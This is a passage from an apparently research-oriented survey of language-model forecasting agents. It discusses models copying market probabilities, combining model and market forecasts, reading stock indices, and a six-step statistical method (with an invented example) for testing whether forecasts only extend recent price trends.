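The agent's clearest advantage was on data series, but not all of it came from the language model. For the temperature questions, which made up a fifth of this group, Murphy used a simple rule instead of the model. The rule counted how often temperatures around the same date in past years had been above the current one, and it worked because temperatures follow the seasons.

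Share prices have no such pattern, and the agent scored 49.6 on share questions, slightly worse than always saying 50%. The other systems in the comparison also scored at chance. Only about a third of the share questions ended in a rise, so always giving the 58% base rate would have scored about 47. There were only 40 share questions, from two forecast dates, and shares tend to rise and fall together, so this sample is too limited to determine whether the agent was better than the base rate.

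To help with share prices, Murphy gave the agent a statistical estimate of the chance of a rise:

estimate = 0.05 × trend + 0.50 × past years + 0.45 × 0.5

Here "trend" is the chance of a rise implied by a straight line through the last 60 prices. "Past years" is the fraction of prices around the same calendar date in the previous five years that were above today's. Murphy gave the trend very little weight because share prices are close to a random walk.

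The other half of the formula is harder to defend. If a share is at a five-year high, almost none of its past prices are above today's, so with a neutral trend the estimate is about 26%. Nothing in the research on past prices justifies an estimate that low. The agent didn't have to accept the tool's estimate, but it did consider it. When forecasting the share price of NextEra Energy, an American power company, the agent listed the tool's estimate of 41% as evidence against a rise, even though the fitted trend pointed up.

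On market questions, the agent's lead over the baseline came entirely from the November questions and depended on the running summary. In a separate comparison, the agent scored 78.9 on these questions without the summary, so it would have done better by repeating the market probability given in its prompt.

Murphy also let the agent look up the last 60 days of prices for questions from two prediction markets, hoping this would help it judge how far to trust the current price. The price history didn't seem to add anything to web search. Murphy suggests that the model may not know how to interpret it. The history may also contain little extra information, because traders can see it too and the current price should already reflect it. Murphy gives no separate score for this tool, so it may still have helped slightly.

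### Copying the market probability

A model that receives a market probability can score well by repeating it. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came close to doing this on ForecastBench. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market probabilities in its prompts. It gave exactly the same number as the market on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the market was half a percentage point. It had the best score of any language model on market questions at the time.

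The same problem arises in other fields. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) describes football forecasters who give a program the bookmakers' odds and then compare its accuracy with the bookmakers'. If the program is almost as accurate, it may only have lost a little of the information in the odds.

A fair test therefore compares the model with the market probability it received. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *AIA Forecaster*, using 76 market questions from ForecastBench's 2024 set. Their system, built at an AI lab of the investment firm Bridgewater, runs several agents that search the news independently. A supervising agent looks for points where they disagree and searches again to settle them. A final step moves the combined probability further from 50%, because the models' forecasts tend to be too close to it.

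| Forecaster | Saw the market probability | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | No | 0.116 |
| Best overall language model in ForecastBench's original results | Yes | 0.109 |
| Language model without search | Yes | 0.103 |
| Market probability alone | – | 0.096 |
| AIA Forecaster | No | 0.085 |
| AIA Forecaster | Yes | 0.075 |

The best overall model from the original results would have improved its score from 0.109 to 0.096 by repeating the market probability in its prompt. Another model did better on these questions but only matched the market. The AIA Forecaster beat the market without being given the market's probability, so it can't have just copied it. The size of its lead is uncertain because there were only 76 questions.

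In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market probability, using results up to August 2026. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market. None scored significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries, since a few of the 527 would seem better by chance.

The test compared these entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes them as doing worse than the price they were shown. The due-date price was about ten days newer than the one in the prompts and was harder to beat. On 3,175 questions for which both prices were available, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. Dominus estimates that repeating the older price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, and 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than that.

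ForecastBench also runs its own standard models with and without the market probability. Their median score was 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. The market probability therefore greatly improved these models' forecasts, but the forecasts were still slightly less accurate than the market probability itself.

Other tests confirm that these questions are hard for models without a market probability or a search tool. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models only the text of questions from Polymarket. On events after the models' training cutoffs, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found that 15 models without search were less accurate than a prediction market even when the market's probability dated from each model's training cutoff, which suggests that the market's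 advantage does not come only from newer information.

Copying market prices also complicates comparisons with people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions for the first time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that nobody had checked whether the top systems were mostly repackaging market prices. The objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer. But the superforecasters had also seen the market probabilities, so both sides could have benefited from copying them.

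Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. The AI system did as well as the market, but according to its explanation for one forecast, it had relied heavily on "market-based trackers". A user who already knows the market probability would learn little from such a forecast, even if it was accurate.

### Averaging a model with the market

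A model can be less accurate than the market and still improve on it in combination. Suppose the final forecast is

market probability + w × (model's probability − market probability)

where w is the weight on the model. Its Brier score is then

market's Brier score − 2wC + w²D

Here D is the average squared gap between the model and the market, where the gap is the model's probability minus the market's. C is the average of the gap multiplied by the market's error (the outcome minus the market's probability). If the model tends to disagree with the market in the right direction, C is positive and the best weight is C ÷ D. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) identifies the same condition, that the model's disagreements must correct the market's errors.

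Alur and colleagues tested this on harder questions about politics, economics and technology. They asked for forecasts at five dates in each of 322 actively traded markets that closed in April and May 2025, for a total of 1,610 questions. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.106, better than either alone.

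By the formula above, these scores imply that the AIA Forecaster's probabilities typically differed from the market's by about 21 percentage points. If the market probability were 70% and the AIA Forecaster's 40%, the combined forecast would be about 60%. Moving a third of the way from the market probability to the model's would have made a user's forecasts slightly more accurate, while switching entirely to the model's would have made them less accurate.

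The evidence for this gain is moderately strong. The 95% interval for the weight on the AIA Forecaster runs from 0.12 to 0.47. It may be too narrow, because five questions about the same market aren't independent.

On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the averaged forecast scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AIA Forecaster's 0.075. The market probability did help as an input to the AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.085 without it in Alur and colleagues' own comparison. They conclude that the market probability added nothing on these questions, but the version that scored 0.075 already had it as an input.

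*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also found that combining a language model's forecast with the market probability could beat the market. It used markets where people bet on whether particular words will come up, for instance in a company's earnings call. The model started from the market probability and adjusted it after reading relevant text. The final forecast averaged the adjusted probability with the original one.

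The gains are likely to be smaller in busy markets. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* reports that the model's forecast corrected a market or forecasting crowd less when more people had taken part in it.

### What a stock index says about other events

Many events have no prediction market, and a user may then give the model a stock index as a rough sign of how things are going. The S&P 500 does react to recessions, elections and wars, but it reacts to many other things as well. A standard simplified formula for the value of shares shows the difficulty:

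price = next year's dividends ÷ (interest rate + risk premium − growth rate)

The risk premium is the extra return investors demand for holding shares, and the growth rate is the expected yearly growth of dividends. If dividends are 2% of the price, the interest rate plus the risk premium, minus the growth rate, must equal 2%. A 10% fall in the index could mean that investors expect dividends to be permanently 10% lower, or that the interest rate or the risk premium has risen by just 0.22 percentage points, with no change in expected profits.

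These explanations lead to different forecasts. Lower expected profits make a recession more likely. Higher interest rates may follow news that the economy is stronger than expected, and a higher risk premium may reflect a crisis abroad. Bond yields can help distinguish between these explanations. Worries about growth are a more likely cause if yields fall along with shares than if yields rise.

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, reviewed the evidence on whether asset prices predict economic growth and inflation, and tested up to 38 indicators, mostly asset prices, in seven rich countries with data from 1959 to 1999. Some asset prices predicted growth in some countries and periods, but an indicator's success in one period was almost useless for predicting its success in the next. Forecasts that combined many of the indicators were more reliable. A single index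 is therefore weak evidence about the economy, even if it predicted the last recession well.

The economist Paul Samuelson joked in 1966 that the stock market had predicted nine of the last five recessions. Taken literally, this means that at most five of nine warnings were right. A warning like that can still be informative. Suppose that a recession starts in 15% of years, and that a large fall in shares comes before 60% of recessions but also happens in 25% of other years. After such a fall, the chance of a recession is

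0.15 × 0.60 ÷ (0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.25) ≈ 30%

The fall doubles the chance of a recession, but a recession remains unlikely. The calculation also has to start from a probability that doesn't already account for the fall. If a prediction market puts the chance of a recession at 30% after shares have fallen, its traders already know about the fall, so a model shouldn't raise the figure again because of it.

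The chances of an election result or a war are harder still to infer from an index. Suppose shares would be worth 2% more if one candidate won than if the other did. If that candidate's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, the index should gain 0.2%. An index with a yearly volatility of 16% moves by about 1% on an ordinary day, so nobody could pick out the change. If a war would cut share prices by 10% and its chance rises from 2% to 5%, the index should fall by 0.3%, while a contract that pays $1 if the war breaks out would go from 2 cents to 5.

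An index can be more useful when a question involves the stock market directly. Karger and colleagues give the example of forecasting the chance that two events both happen. A record high in the S&P 500 probably has nothing to do with whether Spain wins the World Cup, so a forecaster can multiply the two probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of a record high and an American recession would probably overstate the chance of both.

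### A contract on the event itself

A contract on the event itself avoids most of the guesswork, because its payout depends on the outcome being forecast. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, studied five years of bets on the next day's highest temperature in seven American cities. By the end of the first hour of trading, the forecast implied by the market had a typical error about 10% smaller than that of the best single public weather forecast. From one update to the next, the public forecast also moved much further towards the market than the market moved towards it. Traders could see the public forecasts and evidently improved on them.

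Contract prices also need interpretation. If safe investments pay 4% and the platform pays no interest, a contract that will certainly pay $1 in a year is worth about 96 cents today, so a price of 90 cents implies about a 94% chance that the event will happen. In a market with few traders, one person's bet can move the price a long way. The contract's rules may also define the event differently from the user's question, for example by requiring an official announcement before a set date.

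How much a market price improves a forecast also depends on what the forecaster already knows. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) added each company's current share price, market value and latest monthly return to two statistical models that made quarterly forecasts about companies. These data cut the squared error by 0.60% for the simple model, which used a short history of public data, but by only 0.14% for the richer model, which used longer histories and more complex patterns.

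## How to test whether a forecast only extends the recent trend

The six steps below test whether a model's forecasts contain more than the recent trend. They require a batch of forecasts, the inputs behind them and the returns that followed. The forecasts should cover dates after the model's training cutoff, and the prompts should hide names and dates, because otherwise a model could pass every test by reproducing outcomes from its training data.

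The steps in this section use an invented example. A researcher gives a model a share's last twelve monthly returns relative to the S&P 500, the index's own latest return, the VIX, and a score for the tone of the company's recent news. The model forecasts how far the share will beat or trail the index over the next month. The researcher does this for 250 shares at the end of each of twelve months, which gives 3,000 forecasts. The actual relative returns average zero, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The forecasts also average zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

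### Step 1: Fix the baselines in advance

Five simple rules cover most of the ways in which a forecast can look good without containing anything new.

| Baseline | Its forecast | What a tie with it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No change | A return of zero | The forecasts contain little usable information |
| Historical mean | The average of all returns known at the time | The model has picked up the drift and nothing else |
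| Always up | A rise every time, with the base rate as its probability | The hit rate comes from a rising market |
| Momentum | A fixed fraction of the return over a stated past period | The model extends the trend |
| Reversal | Minus a fixed fraction of last month's return | The model bets against the latest move |

The researcher should write down the past periods, the fractions and the score before looking at any results, because someone who chooses the baseline afterwards can make the same model look skilled or useless. For example, a momentum rule and a reversal rule based on the same past return always make opposite predictions, so one of them will be right at least half the time even in random data.

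The researcher should also correlate the model's forecasts with those of each rule, because a model can be as accurate as a trend-following rule without following the trend itself. In the example, the model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the momentum rule's, and both do worse than a forecast of zero. Together, these results suggest that the model is following the trend.

A model can also lose to a baseline only because its forecasts are too large or too small. To check this, the researcher can multiply all the forecasts by a constant chosen on other data or, for a stricter check, use a separate constant for each forecast horizon. For the untrained 8B model that Guo and colleagues tested, separate constants raised the score to 34.2, slightly above the score with a single constant but still well below the trained model's score.

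### Step 2: Split each forecast in two

The next step is to regress the forecasts on the twelve past returns in the prompt, as in the regression that gave GPT-4o's weights earlier. The regression explains part of each forecast. This is the trend part, which anyone could calculate from the twelve returns without a language model. The remainder is uncorrelated with all twelve returns because the regression sets the weights to make it so.

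In the example, past returns explain 85% of the variance of the forecasts. The total variance is 16, so the trend part has a variance of 13.6 (a standard deviation of 3.7 points) and the remainder 2.4 (1.5 points). A share this high means that the model mostly reprocesses the price history, but it doesn't show whether doing so is a mistake.

Forecasts aren't necessarily better when past returns explain less of their variation. In the fine-tuning study by Gao and colleagues, past returns explained 63% of the variation in Qwen3-32B's forecasts, after adjusting for average differences between companies and between months. A warning about extrapolation reduced this to 50%, but the forecasts were still negatively related to actual returns.

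The split also depends on how the researcher describes the past. When Chen and colleagues regressed GPT-4o's rankings on raw weekly returns, the regression explained 35% of the variation. It explained 57% with returns relative to the average of the ten shares, and 84% with past ranks. Much of what the first regression left unexplained was therefore the same trend in another form. A researcher should try several descriptions, including ranks, total returns and volatility, before treating any of the variation as unexplained by the past. This search is fairly safe because the split doesn't use the later returns, so it can't be fitted to them.

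Some of the remainder is randomness in the model's answers. Running the same prompts twice shows how much. If the two sets of forecasts have a correlation of 0.90, about 10% of the variance is random. In the example, that leaves 5% that could reflect the VIX, the news or anything else. Averaging ten runs of each prompt would cut the random variance to a tenth and make any information in the remainder easier to find.

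### Step 3: Test both parts against later returns

The researcher now checks whether either part predicts what happened:

actual return = c + β₁ × trend part + β₂ × remainder + error

A slope of 1 means a part is informative and has the right size. A slope of 0 means the part doesn't help, and a negative slope means it points the wrong way. The example gives these results.

| | Standard deviation | Correlation with later returns | Slope | t-statistic |
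|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend part | 3.7 points | −0.03 | −0.07 | −1.6 |
| Remainder | 1.5 points | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

For correlations this small, the t-statistic is about the correlation times the square root of the number of cases. If all 3,000 cases are independent, the t-statistic for the remainder is 0.02 × √3,000 ≈ 1.1. This is below the usual threshold of about 2, so the test doesn't show that the forecasts contain information beyond the trend.

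They don't rule out a small correlation, either. The 95% interval for the remainder's correlation runs from about −0.02 to 0.06. A true correlation of 0.05 would reach significance in nearly 80% of samples of this size, but detecting one of 0.02 equally often would take about 19,600 cases.

Only β₂ bears on whether the model adds something. A positive β₁ would mean that past returns predict later ones, but that pattern could be exploited just as well with a spreadsheet. The remainder's predictive power can't come from a simple weighted sum of past returns, so a positive β₂ must have another source, which may be the news, the index readings, the model's memory, or a more complicated pattern in prices that the split missed.

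The result must also hold on data that played no part in choosing the model or the prompt. If a researcher tries twenty prompts that all produce worthless remainders and keeps the one with the highest t-statistic, that statistic will average about 1.9. The researcher should choose the prompt using data from some months and calculate β₂ on others.

Da, Huang and Jin (2020), in *Extrapolative Beliefs in the Cross-section*, introduced this split between the part of a forecast that past returns explain and the remainder, using people's rankings on Forcerank. Past returns explained only about 6% of the variation in average rankings, yet both parts predicted the following week's returns with the wrong sign. The remainder therefore contained information that a trader could have used by betting against it. Da and colleagues interpret the remainder as a mood that went beyond extrapolation.

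The remainder of GPT-4o's rankings contained no such signal. Chen and colleagues found that one extra place in the remainder was associated with a daily return 0.0011 percentage points higher over the next week (t = 0.18). When they gave the model 24 weeks of returns instead of 12, the association became negative (t = −1.35). Because they split the rankings using raw returns, this remainder still included some trend-following.

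Adjusting for each company's average return can distort the test if the average covers the whole test period, because it then includes returns from after the forecast. A share's good months must balance its bad ones around that average, so high returns seem to precede low returns even in random data. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the slope of actual returns on the warned model's forecasts was −0.098 with company averages, which was statistically significant, and −0.039 without them, which was not.

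For forecasts of events, the market probability takes the place of the trend part:

outcome − market probability = a + w × (model's probability − market probability) + error

Here w is the model's weight in the previous section's averaging formula. If w is zero, the model's disagreements with the market are uninformative, and copying the market would be just as good.

Alur and colleagues ran a version of this regression in which both weights had to be at least zero and add up to 1. That constraint is sensible for building a combined forecast, but it hides whether a model is harmful, because a model whose disagreements are in the wrong direction gets a weight of zero instead of a negative weight. They scored the combined forecast for each question using weights estimated without that question. When several questions concern the same market, it is safer to estimate the weights without any of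 that market's questions.

The closer the model's forecasts are to the market's, the more questions the test needs, so a model that nearly always copies the market is very hard to test. Suppose the market's errors have a standard deviation of 0.33 and the model typically differs from the market by 10 percentage points. Detecting a true w of 0.2 then takes about 2,100 independent questions. If the model differs by 20 points, it takes about 530.

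Many questions about price levels have no prediction market. For those, the researcher can use the probability from the threshold formula in the previous section as the second input. A model that uses only the current price and its volatility will then get a w near zero.

### Step 4: Change the input

Regressions rely on whatever price histories happened to occur. By editing the histories, the researcher can see directly what moves the forecast.

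| Change | Sound forecaster | Trend-follower |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the order of the returns | Hardly changes a return forecast | Follows whichever return comes last |
| Flip the sign of every return | Stays close to the long-run average | Switches between gains and losses |
| Raise only the last return | Changes very little, and may lower the forecast for a single share | Raises the forecast by a large fraction of the change |
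| Use simulated series of known persistence | Reacts more when persistence is higher | Reacts about equally to all of them |

Shuffling the order of past returns keeps their average and volatility but removes the trend. Momentum and reversal are weak, so the new order justifies only small changes in a return forecast. Order matters more for a volatility forecast, and a forecaster should widen its range when the largest moves come last.

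Flipping the signs does alter the average, but twelve months say little about an index's long-run return. Suppose a forecaster believes that this return is about 0.6% a month, give or take 0.2 points, and that monthly volatility is 4.6%. The right weight on a twelve-month average is

(12 ÷ 4.6²) ÷ (12 ÷ 4.6² + 1 ÷ 0.2²) ≈ 0.022

If the flip changes the average from +1% to −1%, the forecast should fall by about 0.04 percentage points. If the model's forecast instead falls from +2% to −2%, the change is about a hundred times too large.

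Flipping the direction of past returns also separates optimism from trend-following. Suppose the model in the example forecasts +3.0% for one share and −2.4% after the flip. The average of the two, 0.3%, measures its general optimism. Half the difference, 2.7 points, measures its response to the direction of past returns.

A researcher can measure the weight a model gives to one month without a regression, by changing that month's return in the prompt and seeing how far the forecast moves. If the forecast rises by 1.9 points when the last return is raised by 5 points, the weight is 0.38. The researcher should then make the same change to the oldest return and compare the two weights. Any chart, index level or yearly total in the prompt that reflects the changed return has to change too, or the model will receive contradictory data.

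With simulated series, the researcher can calculate how much the forecasts should vary. Across many of the AR(1) series described earlier, with persistence ρ and shocks of standard deviation 20, the best forecasts have a standard deviation of

ρ × 20 ÷ √(1 − ρ²)

The table compares this with the spread of the forecasts in the study by Gao and colleagues.

| Persistence (ρ) | Best forecasts | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B after fine-tuning |
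|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

The original model's forecasts varied almost as much for a series with no persistence as for one with a persistence of 0.4. After fine-tuning, their spread was close to the ideal. Even the 4.0 in the first row is about as good as a forecaster can do without knowing the persistence and the average, because estimating both from 40 values introduces some error.

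Simulated series can also show whether a prompt corrects the bias or merely weakens all reactions. In the same study, the model overreacted most when ρ was 0, but the warning about extrapolation barely changed the measure of overreaction there (from −0.46 to −0.44). The warning had a larger effect when ρ was 1, where the measure went from −0.26 to −0.15.

### Step 5: Remove or replace one input at a time

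Any of the inputs may explain why a model passes or fails the earlier steps. To find out which, the researcher changes the price history, the index readings and the sentiment measure one at a time. Replacing an input is often better than removing it, because replacement preserves the prompt's length and format.

A replacement input should differ from the original only in the respect under test. Sentiment often follows past returns, so a sentiment reading from a random date may contradict the price history. A reading from a date with similar past returns avoids this. If the model can search the web, the researcher also has to block other sources of the same information. When Alur and colleagues tested their system without market probabilities, they blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets.

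Each version should be run several times, with the same number of runs for each. Alur and colleagues found that a single forecast per question had an average Brier score of 0.118 on one ForecastBench set, while the average of ten forecasts scored 0.114. A researcher who averaged ten runs with news but used only one run without it would wrongly attribute the benefit of averaging to the news.

Changing the inputs in the example gives the following results. The second column is the average absolute change in a forecast. For comparison, a forecast of zero has a mean squared error of 64.

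| Prompt | Change in the forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original, run a second time | 1.4 points | 81.3 |
| VIX from another month | 1.4 points | 81.3 |
| News tone from another company | 1.7 points | 81.8 |
| Price history from another share | 4.4 points | 79.5 |
| No price history | 3.3 points | 65.9 |

The first row measures how much the answers vary at random. Changing the VIX moves the forecasts no more than that, so the model doesn't appear to use it. This is reasonable, since the VIX is the same for all 250 shares and can't by itself explain why one should beat another. The model uses the news tone a little, but the difference of 0.5 in squared error has a standard error of about 0.7 and could easily be chance.

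The price history has by far the largest effect on the forecast, and the model would forecast better without it. Giving the model another share's history produces errors of about the same size as giving it the correct one. Together, these results are strong evidence that the model follows the trend without any benefit. In Wang's news ablations, by contrast, the input had no measurable effect on returns or the quality of decisions.

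Inputs can also substitute for one another. In the tests by Alur and colleagues, adding the market probability lowered the Brier score by 0.013 when the model couldn't search for news and by 0.010 when it could. If two inputs contain the same information, removing either one may have no effect even though removing both would. The researcher should therefore also test the model without both inputs.

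### Step 6: Compare the errors

The last step is to test whether the model's errors differ from a baseline's by more than chance. The standard method is the Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each case, the researcher calculates

d = baseline's loss − model's loss

where the loss can be the squared error, the Brier score or another measure. The test statistic is the average of d divided by its standard error. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) credit the test's popularity to this simplicity and to the many kinds of loss it can handle.

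In the example, the average d against a forecast of zero is 64 − 81.3 = −17.3, with a t-statistic of about −14 if the cases are independent. The model's forecasts are clearly worse than always forecasting zero.

The cases are unlikely to be independent, though, because 250 of them share each date. If technology shares surge one month, every forecast that favoured them looks good at once. Let c be the average correlation between the results of two shares on the same date, and m the number of shares per date. The 3,000 cases are then worth only

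3,000 ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × c)

independent ones. With m at 250 and c at just 0.01, this is about 860, and the remainder's t-statistic in step 3 falls from 1.1 to 0.6. Adding more shares can't raise the number above 1,200, whereas adding more months can.

The simplest remedy is to average d within each date and test the twelve averages. With only twelve dates, a t-statistic has to exceed 2.2 instead of about 2. Wang similarly treated all decisions on the same day as one group. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) offers a more general solution for forecasts of many units at once, and applies it to OECD and IMF forecasts of economic growth, whose relative errors were strongly related across countries.

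Forecasts from neighbouring dates can also overlap. If a model makes a six-month forecast every month, consecutive forecasts share five months of returns. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that even when forecasts made k steps ahead are ideal, their errors can be correlated up to k − 1 steps apart. The researcher should either use a standard error that allows for this correlation or keep only every sixth forecast.

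Longer-lasting dependence is a more serious problem. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, found that as dependence increases, the test becomes less able to detect real differences, and beyond a certain point it produces false evidence of differences. A researcher should plot d over time before trusting the result. If the model wins for two years and then loses for two years, there are far fewer independent observations than dates.

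The Diebold-Mariano test compares the accuracy of two sets of forecasts. It is less suitable for testing whether adding the language model's forecast to a regression on past returns improves that regression, because the larger regression has to estimate an extra weight. If the true weight is zero, the estimate will still differ from zero by chance, which adds noise to the forecasts. The larger regression should therefore do slightly worse, even though the two would be equally accurate if the true weights were known.

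Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this noise. For each case they calculate

(actual − small)² − [(actual − large)² − (small − large)²]

where "small" and "large" are the forecasts of the two regressions. The last term removes the penalty for noise. If the average is positive and its t-statistic exceeds 1.645, the larger regression is better at the 5% level. The threshold is below 2 because the test looks for improvement only.

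In 48 sets of simulations, Clark and West set the threshold so that the test should find a false improvement 10% of the time. The uncorrected test typically found one less than 1% of the time, so it would also miss many real improvements. The corrected test typically found one about 8% of the time. As *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020) points out, the corrected statistic doesn't exactly follow a normal distribution, but the normal approximation works reasonably well.

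Suppose the researcher estimates both regressions on the first four months of the example and tests them on the other eight. The small regression has a mean squared error of 64.00 and the large one 64.03, so the language model seems to make the forecasts slightly worse. Subtracting the average squared gap between the two regressions' forecasts, 0.15, gives the large regression a corrected error of 63.88. The improvement of 0.12 over the small regression has a t-statistic of about 0.9 even before grouping by date, well below 1.645.

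This agrees with step 3. Clark and West show that their corrected difference is positive when the small regression's errors are related to the gap between the two forecasts. Here that gap comes mainly from the remainder, so both tests check whether the remainder explains what past returns missed.

Diebold argues in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that the Diebold-Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, and that simpler comparisons on the full sample are usually better for choosing between models. This is a fair point about ordinary regressions, but a language model's forecasts for dates before its training cutoff may reflect memory, so holding out later data is still necessary.

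### How many forecasts are enough

The number of forecasts determines whether any of these steps can give a clear answer. For a hit rate, the number needed to tell a true rate p from 50% is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The last column of the table shows how many forecasts the researcher would need to test the correlation between forecasts and returns instead.

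| True hit rate | Corresponding correlation | Forecasts needed, testing the hit rate | Forecasts needed, testing the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.03 | 19,600 | 8,000 |
| 52% | 0.06 | 4,900 | 2,000 |
| 53% | 0.09 | 2,200 | 890 |
| 55% | 0.16 | 780 | 320 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 190 | 80 |

Collecting 4,900 independent forecasts for a single index would take about 400 years at one per month, or about 19 years at one per trading day. Testing the correlation takes about 60% fewer forecasts because it uses the size of each move as well as its direction. That reduction assumes normally distributed returns, and a few extreme returns can make it smaller.

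The table also assumes a market without drift. In a rising market, a model differs from an "always up" rule only when it predicts "down". If it does that in 10% of months, a ten-year test contains only twelve forecasts that distinguish the two.

### Reading the results together

Following the trend is sometimes right, for instance where momentum is strong. If a regression of new outcomes on the trend part of the forecast gives a slope near 1, the model is extending the trend by about the right amount. The forecast is then good, though a momentum rule would produce it with less computation.

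The invented example is less favourable. Its forecasts mostly repeat past returns. The part that extends the trend is slightly negatively related to later returns, and the rest adds nothing measurable, so the user would do better to forecast zero.

| Pattern on new data | Reading |
|---|---|
| High hit rate, but no better than "always up" | The base rate explains the result |
| Past returns explain most of the forecast, and neither part predicts returns | Trend-following without a visible benefit |
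| The trend part has a slope near 1, and the remainder has a slope near zero | Trend-following is justified, but a simple rule would do as well |
| The trend part has a positive slope well below 1 | The trend is real, but the model over-extrapolates |
| The trend part has a clearly negative slope | The model extends trends that tend to reverse |
| The remainder has a clearly positive slope, even after grouping by date | The forecast contains information beyond the measured trend |
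| The remainder predicts returns only before the training cutoff | Memory is a likely explanation |
| The remainder has a clearly negative slope | The model has information but uses it in the wrong direction |
| The remainder's slope is near zero, with a wide interval | The test needs more independent forecasts |
| Replacing an input changes the forecasts but not their accuracy | The model uses the input without a visible benefit |
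| The forecasts lose to zero on squared error but have a positive correlation with returns | The forecasts may be useful after shrinking them |
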